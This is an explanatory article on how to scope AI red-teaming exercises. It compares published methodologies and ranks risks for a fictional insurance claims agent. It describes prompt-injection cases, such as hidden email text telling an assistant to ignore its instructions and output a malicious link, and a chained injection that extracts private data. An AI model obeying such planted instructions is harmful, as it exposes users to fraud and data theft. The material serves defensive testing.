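# Risk-based scoping in AI red teaming: threat assessment, checklists and mitigation planning

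## What scoping decides in an AI red-teaming exercise

AI red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Computer-security teams later adopted the term, and AI developers took it from them. The testers may be a company's own staff, outside experts, members of the public or other AI models. They may test a language model on its own or a whole product that contains one.

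An AI product can fail in more ways than anyone can test. A language model accepts any text and can answer the same request differently on a second try, and the product around it adds databases, tools and users. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, calls the possible uses of these tools infinite and accepts that testers will miss some weaknesses. Someone therefore has to choose what to test, and scoping is the stage of an exercise where they do so. It produces the scope, a written statement of what the team will test and for which harms, who will do the testing, how, and within what limits. An exercise is one red-teaming project, from the decision to run it to the follow-up of its findings.

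Deciding what to test is hard, even for applications already in use. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media development authority, brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative-AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. Nearly all the applications were already live, some for a limited group of users. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) still describes this decision as "a non-trivial exercise". According to its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, running tests and computing numbers was the easy part, while participants struggled to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

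Scoping takes a small share of the work in a red-teaming exercise, but a mistake in it can waste most of the rest. Ofcom estimated that a fictional social media company would need 143 person-days to test a new chatbot for eating-disorder content, including 12 to set objectives and agree the scope and 55 to run the tests. The estimates are for a company doing this for the first time, but scoping's share of the total is plausible.

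### Risk, threat, vulnerability, mitigation

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, gives the example of a company's assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user an email containing hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and output a malicious link. Practitioners call this prompt injection, which means using text to get a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user.

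The scammer is the threat, meaning an actor or event that could cause harm. A careless user or the AI system itself can also be a threat, even without malicious intent. The vulnerability is the weakness that lets the threat cause harm. Here it is in the model, because language models often fail to separate instructions from the material they process. If the user clicks the link, the harm might be stolen data or malware on their computer. A risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity, so the same malicious link poses a larger risk in a hospital's mail system than in a hobby club's.

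A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that strips links out of summaries. The risk that remains with mitigations in place is called residual risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that defences against prompt injection can reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and that a designer should assume a model fed untrusted text may output anything. Red teaming does not itself mitigate risks. At Microsoft, the red team finds them and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

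### Penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

Red teaming overlaps with several older kinds of testing. In a penetration test, security experts attack a computer system to find ways in. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) draws on the security literature to distinguish this from red teaming, which models a particular adversary and maps the vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view. The distinction is less clear in practice. One of Microsoft's AI red-teaming operations found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated software component, which could let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a crafted file. A penetration tester could also have reported this ordinary software flaw.

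A benchmark gives every model the same fixed prompts, so the scores are comparable. Red teamers adjust as they go and can spend more time on a phrasing that starts to work. This makes their results harder to compare, and Ofcom points out that even two exercises within one organisation may not support a claim that one model is safer than another. However, benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined, so they help less when a model acquires an ability nobody has written test questions for.

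An audit checks a system or organisation against stated requirements and ends in a judgement. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from earlier security researchers that treating red teaming as an audit can lead people to share less about possible vulnerabilities. This is probably because an engineer who expects a grade has little incentive to point the testers at the part she worries about.

The scope of an AI red-teaming exercise has to settle which risks the exercise can catch, who should take part and with what resources. A 2023 US presidential order defined red teaming broadly, as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and with the developer's help. Feffer and colleagues object that this definition leaves all three questions open.

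### The five questions of a scope

Scoping decides five questions: which system the team will test, for which harms, caused by which actors, with what access, and within what limits. Most of the published guidance amounts to some version of these questions. Feffer and colleagues offer a longer list of similar questions, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) condenses some of them into one: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The email assistant example shows how much depends on each answer.

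Scoping decides how much of the system testers can examine. Testers who receive only the language model can establish that it obeys instructions hidden in a text, but not whether the mail program would make the resulting link clickable or whether a filter would catch it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that real attackers ignore the boundary between AI and ordinary software and attack whichever part is weakest, so a team that tests only one side is no longer imitating an attacker. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover an application's internal functions, used a further injection to generate a script that ran those functions, and then executed the script to extract private user data. A test of the model alone could have found one or two of these steps, but not that they led to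 private user data.

The choice of harms determines what counts as a finding. A team that looks for data theft will plant hidden instructions in emails. A team worried about bad summaries will feed the assistant long, muddled threads and check whether a deadline got lost. Neither team learns much about the other's problem. Teams looking for different harms can also judge the same response in opposite ways. The testers of Changi Airport's visitor chatbot measured false refusals, the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered, but a team looking only for dangerous output would have counted those refusals as successes.

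Scoping also decides which actor the testers play. Testers playing a scammer find out whether a determined person can defeat the safeguards, while those playing an ordinary employee who asks for a summary find failures that need no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on harmful content than when someone deliberately extracts it, but they note that most safety research assumes hostile intent. The actor can also be someone inside the organisation. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal knowledge bot disclose confidential intellectual property.

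The access testers are given also affects what they can find. Ahmad and colleagues compare versions of a model at different stages. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal the model's underlying capabilities, but it gives the developer little evidence about the safety of the finished product, and the findings may be obsolete by launch. Testing the deployed product covers everything, including the monitoring and enforcement around it, but by then the public is already using it. For the email assistant, testers who can only send messages from outside have the same access as a scammer. Testers who can also read the operator's hidden instructions will find weaknesses faster, including some that no scammer could reach.

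Scoping is limited by time, money, law and the test's own written rules, which practitioners call rules of engagement. Ofcom observes that a bad actor may spend hours on one long conversation with a model, which testers on a budget often cannot match. The law can rule out some tests entirely. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in Britain, so a company there cannot test directly whether its image generator will produce it. If the rules allow the email assistant's testers to write only to dummy mailboxes, they can show that a malicious link appears but not how many employees would click on it.

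A report of "no serious weaknesses found" therefore means little unless the scope is reported with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that can significantly change the outcome.

### Risk-based, coverage-based and exploratory scoping

In risk-based scoping, a team decides how much effort to spend testing for a harm by how likely it is and how much it would matter, even if the harm is awkward to test and appears on no standard list. The term "risk-based" is common in industry guidance; the security non-profit OWASP (2025), for example, describes its guide to red teaming generative AI as a "structured, risk-based methodology". Sinha and colleagues argue that a team should weigh the size of each risk against the likelihood that someone exploits it, because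 red teaming consumes a lot of resources and the range of possible attacks is very wide.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible impacts and working backwards to the ways an adversary could cause them. They ask what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot decode base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters, won't follow malicious instructions written in it, so testing for that would waste the team's time. A model deserves more attention when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone with a short story.

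The Singapore pilot has many examples of context shaping which risks participants prioritised. The makers of a recruitment tool put unfair bias high on their list, a hospital worried about factual errors and wrong follow-up recommendations in its report summaries, and a software company worried about insecure code. Participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to test content safety in public-facing applications.

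The weak point of risk-based scoping is that someone must estimate how likely each risk is before testing starts. If the estimate is wrong, the team tests the wrong risks and may never find out, because it spent no time on those it ranked low.

Coverage-based scoping avoids that bet by testing every category in a taxonomy of harms. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, describes a comprehensive view of the "harm surface" as the main aim of existing practice. The best argument for coverage-based scoping is that undirected testers drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, according to *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), which adds that rewards for easily identified harms make this worse. The paper's remedy was to generate each tester's instructions from a template with up to five items filled in at random, including the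 safety rule to break, how aggressive to be and which demographic group to target. With 225 testers and 8,360 dialogues, the method spread attacks more evenly over the intended area than two earlier exercises did.

The same study also shows where coverage stops. The researchers sorted dialogues by theme and compared three red-teaming datasets with real conversations that users of a proprietary system had flagged for undesired behaviour. One theme, which they labelled "Advice, Recommendation", came out like this:

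| Source of the dialogues | Dialogues compared | In the advice theme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations flagged by users | 3,165 | 954 | 30% |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 3,767 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Public event at the DEF CON hacker conference | 3,883 | 16 | 0.4% |
| STAR | 3,976 | 52 | 1.3% |

The table suggests that testers and users were troubled by rather different things, and that covering a list evenly does not help with what the list leaves out. It does not prove that a third of the real harm went untested, because users may flag an answer only because it is annoying, and a neighbouring theme of recommendations and fact-seeking holds another 232 of the DEF CON dialogues. STAR also concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes by design.

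Exploratory scoping lets testers work without a list of risks. It is most useful for finding failures that nobody would have thought to list. When OpenAI opened the speech features of its GPT-4o model to red teamers, they found that the model sometimes replied, unprompted, in an imitation of the user's own voice. A ranking of known risks could easily have missed that. Ahmad and colleagues therefore often give testers open-ended instructions when the aim is to understand new risks. But testers can drift, as Weidinger and colleagues describe, and a short deadline makes this worse. Feffer and colleagues report that some testers who were short of time kept returning to one area because harmful output was easy to get there.

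Most teams would benefit from mixing the three. Some of the organisations that Feffer and colleagues studied used a broad first round to decide what to examine more closely. At OpenAI, internal staff usually set the first priorities, and outside experts then refine or broaden them. A team with a risk-based scope can similarly reserve part of its budget for light testing of the low-ranked categories and for some free exploration, which is the check on the ranking that takes the fewest resources.

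### The claims assistant

The claims assistant is a fictional product of a fictional travel insurer. It is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. It handles 40,000 conversations a month, all by email, and pays claims of up to 500 euros without human approval.

It has these parts:

- a mailbox, where customers describe what happened and attach receipts, medical certificates or airline notices as documents or photographs
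- a converter, which turns the attachments into text
- a language model, which the insurer rents from an outside developer and supplies with standing instructions
- a document store with the insurer's policy terms
- a claims database, which holds each customer's policy number, bank details and earlier claims
- a payment tool, which transfers money
- a queue for the insurer's human claims handlers

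Suppose a customer's suitcase arrives two days late and she claims 180 euros for clothes. The model receives her email and the converted text of her receipts. It sends a search query to the document store, which returns the passages on delayed baggage. Fetching documents for a model to use in its answer is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model also looks up her record in the claims database, then decides whether the policy covers the claim, and for how much.

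If the model approves the claim, it sends the claim number, the amount and the account details to the payment tool, which transfers the 180 euros. The model then writes the outcome to the claims database and emails the customer. If the customer had claimed 900 euros, the payment tool would have held the transfer and placed the claim in the human queue, where a claims handler would see the model's summary and recommendation with the original email and attachments. If the customer replies, the model receives the whole conversation again, including her new message.

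## How published methodologies arrange the scoping stage

Security organisations, a government institute and several AI companies have published methods for planning a red-teaming exercise. The methods share most of their tasks: describing the system, working out what could go wrong, agreeing the limits, running the tests and reporting the results. They differ in when the team assesses risk and who makes the decisions.

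Methodologies differ partly because people use "risk assessment" to mean different things. It can mean ranking a company's applications to decide which to test, weighing the possible harms from one application to decide what to test it for, or grading weaknesses after testers have found them. An early "risk assessment" step in one method and a late one in another may therefore be different tasks.

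### Setting priorities before the exercise

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) describes a red-teaming strategy in eight parts:

1. Risk-based scoping. The team ranks applications by how critical they are and how badly a failure would hurt the business. It favours those that handle sensitive data or guide high-stakes actions, and it considers what the application has the power to do, since an agent can cause harm in ways that a translator can't.
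2. Cross-functional collaboration. Legal, risk and security staff agree on the metrics, the performance thresholds and who hears about a serious finding.
3. Tailored assessment approaches. The team decides how much testers should know in advance, or whether they should start as if an attacker had already broken in.
4. Clear objectives. Examples are extracting critical data and disrupting an important business process.
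5. Threat modelling and vulnerability assessment. The team works out what could go wrong and how.
6. Model reconnaissance and application decomposition. Testers study how the model and the application around it work.
7. Attack modelling and exploitation. Testers devise realistic attacks and carry them out.
8. Risk analysis and reporting. The team analyses what it found and recommends mitigations.

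OWASP says this strategy was inspired by an existing threat-analysis method, PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis), particularly by PASTA's focus on risk, context and collaboration between departments.

In part 1 the team ranks applications, and it doesn't model threats to the chosen one until part 5. Suppose the travel insurer also runs a tool that drafts marketing emails and a chatbot that answers staff questions about annual leave. The team can easily rank the claims assistant first without a threat model, because it pays out money and reads medical certificates. But the insurer can't tell from the ranking whether to worry more about forged receipts or leaked bank details.

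OWASP is not strict about the order. The quick-start steps in the same guide begin with objectives and scope together, followed by the choice of team and then threat modelling. OWASP tells newcomers to pick their most business-critical models, or those that handle sensitive data, so that they can "get started, gather momentum and show value". Its *AI Red Teaming* page recommends starting with an inventory of every AI system in operation, which helps keep forgotten systems from being left out of the ranking.

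A quick ranking can still mislead. An internal assistant that can search everyone's files may well deserve a higher rank than a public chatbot that only gives a shop's opening hours, even though OWASP suggests that internal applications might be less risky than public ones. OWASP's guide describes attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, presented at a security conference in 2024, that exploited weak search permissions to expose sensitive data. OWASP also warns that attackers can simply ask assistants built on retrieval-augmented generation for such data in plain language.

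NVIDIA also sets priorities above the level of a single test. In its AI red team's framework, the top layer is governance, risk and compliance, which sets security requirements for the whole business. It defines three broad risks: a technical compromise, damage to the company's reputation, and a breach of rules that leads to fines or lost business. The bottom layer is the development of the AI system, from first idea to retirement. The testing has four parts: reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities, and harm and abuse.

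One weakness can belong to more than one of these parts. For example, some applications run a language model's output as program code. An attacker who gets in by prompt injection is exploiting the model, but running unchecked output is an ordinary software mistake. NVIDIA's framework gives security engineers and machine-learning researchers a common place to record the problem. NVIDIA says its methodology organises processes but does not prescribe them, so a team that adopts it still has to decide what to test first.

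Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's method in four steps: choosing the testers, deciding which versions of the model they can use, giving them interfaces and instructions, and turning their findings into repeatable evaluations. The choice of testers depends on the areas OpenAI wants to test, so threat modelling comes before the exercise. The threat modelling draws on early evaluation results, past problems with the company's content policies and the expected uses of the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised areas such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading pictures and biased representation. Setting the scope first makes sense when expert time is a large part of the cost, because it avoids recruiting specialists for areas that won't be tested.

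### Fixing the scope before listing the risks

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) assumes that an organisation already knows which system it wants to test. Version 1.10 has fifteen steps, grouped into three processes:

- Planning and preparation (steps 1 to 5). The organisation decides to launch a red team, finds the money and people, writes a plan that includes the scope, prepares a test environment and confirms whom to alert if something goes wrong.
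- Planning and conducting attacks (steps 6 to 10). The team develops risk scenarios, turns them into attack scenarios, runs the attacks, keeps records and finishes up afterwards.
- Reporting and improvement (steps 11 to 15). The team analyses the results, has stakeholders review a report and delivers the final version. The system's managers then plan and make improvements, and someone follows up and repeats tests where necessary.

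The red team sets the scope in step 3. It gets diagrams of the system, traces how information flows between the language model and the other components, and records the defences already in place. It then decides how much inside knowledge testers will have and whether they will attack the live system or a copy, and identifies who the attackers might be and where they might get in. It also decides whether testers must make an attack succeed or only show that it is possible.

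Many of these choices depend on who made each component. The insurer rents its language model, so it can usually do only black-box testing of the model, in which testers see only inputs and outputs. The developer's terms may also limit how many queries testers can send. If the insurer built the payment tool itself, testers can read its code and design documents, which is white-box testing. The institute expects a single exercise to combine the two.

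The team develops risk scenarios in step 6, with help from experts in the relevant field and from the people who manage the system. The institute requires these scenarios to address seven topics, including toxic output, fairness, privacy and robustness. This makes the method partly coverage-based, but the team can set a lower standard where a topic hardly applies. For instance, a system that handles no personal information doesn't need strong privacy protection.

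Scoping and risk assessment overlap across the numbered steps. The proposal that management considers in step 1 must already describe threats and vulnerabilities. In step 3 the team lists candidate attackers and points of access, but it makes the final choice only once it has attack scenarios. It can also revise the schedule as it develops the scenarios. The institute gained some practical experience before this revision of the guide by red teaming systems that use retrieval-augmented generation.

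OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate project from the one that produced the 2025 guide, uses a similar order. Its *5. AI security testing* lists eight steps: define the objectives and scope, understand the system, identify threats, develop attack scenarios, run the tests, assess the risks, prioritise and mitigate them, and test the fixes. Risk assessment comes sixth because here it means documenting the weaknesses that testers found. Some judgement about risk comes earlier. When preparing to test for prompt injection, testers are told to remove any attack whose risk the organisation would accept, but save it in case the organisation becomes less tolerant.

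OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases when OWASP opened a draft for public comment in July. During planning and scoping, the team defines its objectives, assembles people with the right skills and sets the rules of engagement. After reconnaissance, it maps every point where someone could reach or influence the system. It then compares the map with published lists of threats to produce a concrete test plan.

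In the later phases, testers attack the system and then check whether a successful attack can persist beyond one conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. They grade severity in the sixth phase, when they know which data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread. Successful attacks then become regression tests, which developers rerun whenever they change the system.

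NeuralTrust's account of the planning phase doesn't mention ranking applications, probably because the manual is for testers, who usually work on a target that somebody else has chosen. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists both the manual and the 2025 guide, so a company could use the guide to choose an application and the manual to test it.

### Testing before ranking the harms

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* is organised around who will test, what they will test and how. It recommends recruiting security specialists alongside ordinary users who had no part in developing the product. For a chatbot that helps healthcare providers, the team should also include medical experts. The testers may work on the underlying model, the finished application or both, with and without mitigations.

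In the first, open-ended round, testers explore the system and record anything that looks problematic, and the team turns their examples into a list of harms with definitions. In later rounds, testers work from the list and add to it, while the team prioritises harms by how severe they are and where they are likely to appear. Microsoft recommends finishing a first round of manual testing before building systematic measurements. It also warns readers not to treat individual examples as evidence of how common a harm is, because ten screenshots of a chatbot's insulting replies could come from ten conversations or ten thousand.

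### What each order gains and loses

The table compares the parts of each method that bear on scoping.

| Method | Inputs | Outputs | Who decides | Where risk assessment falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 guide | Business impact, data sensitivity, what the application can do | Ranked applications, thresholds, objectives, threat model | Legal, risk and security staff by consensus, with system owners | Applications in part 1, threats in part 5, findings in part 8 |
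| NeuralTrust on the OWASP manual's draft | Objectives, available skills, the system's design and defences | Rules of engagement, map of the system, test plan | The team running the exercise | Severity of findings in phase 6 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | System diagrams, uses, existing defences, origin of components | Test plan, then risk and attack scenarios | The red team, in consultation with the system's manager; management approves the launch | Threats outlined in step 1, risk scenarios in step 6 |
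| OWASP, AI Exchange | Organisational, legal and risk requirements | Objectives, list of threats, attack scenarios | No particular role | Threats in step 3, findings in step 6 |
| Microsoft | The product's field, the model and the application | Assignments for testers, list of harms, priorities | The team planning the exercise | After a first round of open-ended tests |
| NVIDIA | Company-wide requirements, stage of development, technologies in use | A shared framework for tests and findings | Governance, risk and compliance set requirements | Broad risks at the top, individual weaknesses in context |
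| Ahmad and colleagues (OpenAI) | Early results, past policy problems, expected uses | Areas to test, choice of testers, access, instructions | Internal teams first, with additions from outside experts | Before recruitment, and again when testers grade findings |

OWASP's 2025 order is most useful to a company with many AI applications. Without a ranking, the company might test whichever product has the most enthusiastic manager or the nearest launch date. A ranking also helps the security team justify its choices to whoever controls the budget. The drawback is that people rank the applications before examining them. They may treat a summarising tool as harmless because it only produces text, without realising that staff approve payments based on its summaries.

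In Japan's sequence, the team learns about the system in detail before anyone writes a scenario. It knows which components it may attack and what information it will have, so it is less likely to spend time on a scenario it has no permission to test. But the team also commits money, prepares the test environment and may hire an outside firm before it has worked out the scenarios in detail.

Suppose the insurer sensibly decides in step 3 to test a copy of the claims assistant with the payment tool switched off. In step 6, an experienced claims handler suggests a scenario in which a customer sends the same 480-euro claim in five separate emails, hoping the assistant pays each one. The testers can see whether the model approves all five, but to find out whether the payment tool would block the duplicates, they would have to change the environment. Otherwise, that question stays unanswered. The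 insurer could avoid most such problems by spending perhaps an afternoon asking the claims handlers for their worst scenarios before it builds the test environment.

Microsoft's first round has the same strengths and weaknesses as other exploratory scoping. It also needs a working system and people with time to explore it, so the list of harms may be finished too late to influence the design.

The differences are smaller for a company that has already chosen its product. In that case, OWASP's 2025 guide and Japan's guide both put the decision about how much testers will know ahead of the team's detailed account of what could go wrong. Such a company could use Japan's order and review the scope again after step 6. A company with dozens of applications should rank them first, even if only roughly.

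### Who sets the scope

In most of these methods, the organisation that builds or runs the system also decides how to test it. Critics object that such an organisation can choose a reassuring result by choosing the scope. The argument goes like this:

1. An exercise can only find weaknesses that its scope lets testers look for.
2. The developer chooses the scope.
3. The developer benefits from a reassuring result.
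4. Outsiders can't see enough of the scope to allow for its gaps.
5. A developer can therefore get a reassuring result for a system with serious weaknesses, and outsiders won't be able to tell.

Feffer and colleagues supplied much of the evidence for this argument in 2024, but their complaint was mainly about public policy. They accepted that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as an answer to every concern about AI safety "verges on security theater".

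Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises on systems from the early years of commercial chatbots, including Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. Some developers used language models as testers and a classifier to decide which replies were offensive. The classifier was trained on existing datasets that contained only certain kinds of offensive reply.

*AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares red teaming to testing a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars might give its testers lockpicks and rope, while one that fears con artists might give them staff files. If the bank fears con artists but hands out lockpicks, a vault that stays shut can give it a false sense of security, even without any bad intent. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and related tools and found that many have built-in assumptions about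 the attacker. A company that relies on a ready-made tool therefore lets the toolmaker choose part of the test's scope.

The second premise is true of OpenAI's method, in which internal teams usually set the first priorities. It is less clearly true of Japan's, in which the red team determines the scope and the person who plans the attacks must be independent of the manager responsible for the system. But that manager also allocates the budget, assigns staff and may hire the outside firm that plans the attacks. An attack planner can therefore be formally independent and still know that the manager will decide about the next contract.

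The premise about incentives depends on who will read the result. The insurer loses money if its testers miss a way to steal from the payment tool, so it has good reason to want bad news early. The incentive changes when the reader is a regulator or a customer, or when a finding would delay a launch tied to someone's bonus. Feffer and colleagues analysed public comments sent to the US standards agency NIST and concluded that the public discussion of red teaming served more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution. Their analysis is evidence about how people talk about red teaming and doesn't show that any particular company rigged a scope.

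Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what developers should disclose. Developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and released the full set of 38,961 attacks in only one of those. They usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts. Some of this secrecy was reasonable, since a detailed account of a national-security weakness could help someone exploit it. Still, outsiders could not judge how thorough most of the exercises had been.

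I find the argument convincing as a claim about what a developer could do.

 It does not establish how often developers do it, and the replies below each answer a different part of it.

One response is to bring in outside testers. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts make results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

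Under OpenAI's four steps, the company still picks the experts, the model version and the instructions. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that testers gain early access to new models, which can help their research or business. A tester who values that access may hesitate to embarrass the company that grants it. The paper, written by OpenAI staff, concludes that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers.

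Hiring outsiders helps only if they are competent. In 2026 OWASP published criteria for judging companies that sell red-teaming services or automated tools. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good signs include reproducible tests over several turns of conversation, custom attacks that produce new findings, and human review of any serious result. Warning signs include presenting a stock collection of known attacks as original work, promising complete coverage, and testing only what a model writes when the product can also take actions.

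OWASP separates simple systems, such as chatbots and document assistants, from advanced ones that use tools or coordinate several agents. The claims assistant would count as advanced because it can transfer money. The insurer should therefore expect a vendor to measure how often the assistant uses its tools unsafely and to have a safe environment for testing destructive actions. It should also ask how the vendor calculates severity, who can see the test data and how long the vendor keeps it.

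These criteria protect a buyer who wants a serious test from a vendor who can't provide one. They help much less when the buyer wants reassurance, because the buyer pays for the work and can leave the payment tool out of the contract. A good vendor might object, but it could lose the job to one that doesn't.

Public exercises give the developer less say over the scope. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* responds to complaints that in-house teams know too much about the system, lack diversity and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would recognise. It describes three exercises held in 2024. In one, 457 people enrolled to attack three language models in scenarios that a NIST programme had defined, such as getting a meal planner to give dangerous food advice or a film guide to reveal spoilers. Another, in Singapore, tested for bias across nine countries and languages,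 using a method that partner institutes had developed.

The developers did not write those scenarios, which answers the second premise, but they may still control whether their product takes part. In the third exercise, held at a security conference, model owners applied to join and the organisers chose from the applications, so a developer with something to hide could stay away. The case for public exercises also comes largely from people who organised them, and scenarios about film spoilers don't reveal much about a system that handles medical records or money.

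Disclosure lets other people judge the scope while the developer still chooses it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could publish which versions they tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and some examples that influenced decisions. OpenAI has published such details in the reports accompanying its major models. Feffer and colleagues propose more demanding questions, including why the team chose one vulnerability over others, what level of risk it would accept and why it withheld any details.

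OWASP's AI Exchange also requires testers of agents to define the minimum coverage in advance and report every untested category of threat as a finding. If the insurer never tested for hidden instructions in photographs, its report would have to list that gap alongside the weaknesses it found. A regulator or business partner could then ask why, and the insurer would find it harder to present a narrow test as a broad one. However, the list can only include threats that somebody thought of, and it helps only if the reader has enough expertise to recognize a poor reason for a gap.

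## Ranking systems and risks when testing time is limited

A company with limited testing time has to rank its AI systems, then rank the risks within each system it chooses. The second ranking is harder because it requires comparing harms as different as a leaked medical certificate and a tactless email.

### Sorting systems into tiers

Companies sort their systems into tiers to decide which get a full exercise, which get a short one and which get a few standard tests. Few need an exact ranking. OWASP recommends classifying each system by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. Exposure (who can get text in front of the model) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo a mistake) also help in judging impact. In OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, examples of what a model's output might do range from adding an entry to a database to closing a watertight door on a ship.

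The travel insurer might sort four of its systems like this:

| System | What it does without approval | Data | Who can get text to the model | Can staff undo a mistake? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant | Pays up to 500 euros | Medical and bank details | Any customer | Rarely, once money has left | 1 |
| Summariser of medical reports | Nothing, but claims handlers rely on it | Medical details | Customers and their doctors | Usually, if somebody notices | 2 |
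| Marketing email drafter | Nothing | Very little | Marketing staff | Yes, before sending | 3 |
| Annual leave chatbot | Nothing | Staff handbook | Employees | Yes | 3 |

Only employees can log in to the summariser, but outsiders write the reports it reads, so a customer could hide instructions in one. For this reason, the exposure column covers who can get text into a system rather than who has an account.

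Setting the tier by the most worrying column is safer than using an average, which can hide one serious risk when the other three columns look safe. An agent that reads only public data and takes orders only from staff still belongs in the top tier if it can delete the company's backups. But applied strictly, this rule puts nearly everything in the top tier, so the insurer has to let a column put a system there only when the risk is serious.

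With 60 tester-days a year, the insurer could give 40 to the claims assistant, 15 to the summariser and 5 to the other two combined. It should review the tiers whenever a system gains a new tool. For example, if the marketing team lets the drafter send its own emails, staff can no longer catch a mistake before customers see it.

### Expected loss and the risk matrix

Within a system, the team can start by dropping threats that don't matter. OWASP's overview suggests going through a catalogue of threats, asking whether each applies in theory and then how much harm it would do in this particular use. For example, a team doesn't need to defend against an attack that reconstructs a model's training data if the data isn't sensitive. OWASP reports many cases of companies protecting themselves against threats that don't matter for their use.

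The simplest way to compare the remaining risks is by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. If a harm has a 10% chance of happening this year and would cost 50,000 euros, the expected loss is 5,000 euros. This is an average over many similar years, since in any one year the company loses either nothing or 50,000 euros.

Most companies instead use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a rating in each cell. The scales are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. According to the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, quoted in Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), most large organisations use such scoring methods somewhere.

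Suppose the insurer rates likelihood from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points. It rates impact as 1 below 20,000 euros, 2 up to 100,000, 3 up to 500,000, 4 up to a million and 5 above that. It multiplies the two ratings to get a score. Here are four risks of the claims assistant over one year, with invented estimates:

| Risk | Probability | Cost in euros | Expected loss in euros | Matrix score |
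|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly refuses valid claims | Nearly 100% | 72,000 | 72,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| It discloses customers' medical records to an outsider | 2% | 2,000,000 | 40,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Fraudsters obtain payments by hiding instructions in attachments | 35% | 80,000 | 28,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| A bereaved customer gets a tactless reply, which spreads online | 90% | 15,000 | 13,500 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

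Both methods rank wrongful refusals first. But the matrix ranks fraud last, below a tactless email, even though fraud's expected loss is twice as large. It also gives the email the same score as a leak of medical records, which has three times the email's expected loss.

The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, designed for ordinary software, has a more detailed version of the matrix. The tester scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9, including the attackers' motive and how easily they could exploit the weakness, and averages them. The tester does the same for impact, then uses a three-by-three grid to combine the two results into a severity rating. In OWASP's worked example, the likelihood is medium, and the severity is high if the tester uses technical impact, such as lost data, but low if the tester uses business impact. OWASP recommends using business impact where good information about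 it exists.

Averaging can also distort the ratings. A weakness that is exploitable only in theory scores 1 for ease of exploitation, but if it scores 9 on the other seven likelihood factors, its average is 8. OWASP classes that as "high" likelihood, even though hardly anyone could exploit the weakness. The privacy scale also compresses differences, since exposing millions of people's data scores 9, only three times the score for exposing one person's. OWASP lets companies change the factors and weights, and its page refers readers to more mature methods.

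### How a matrix misleads

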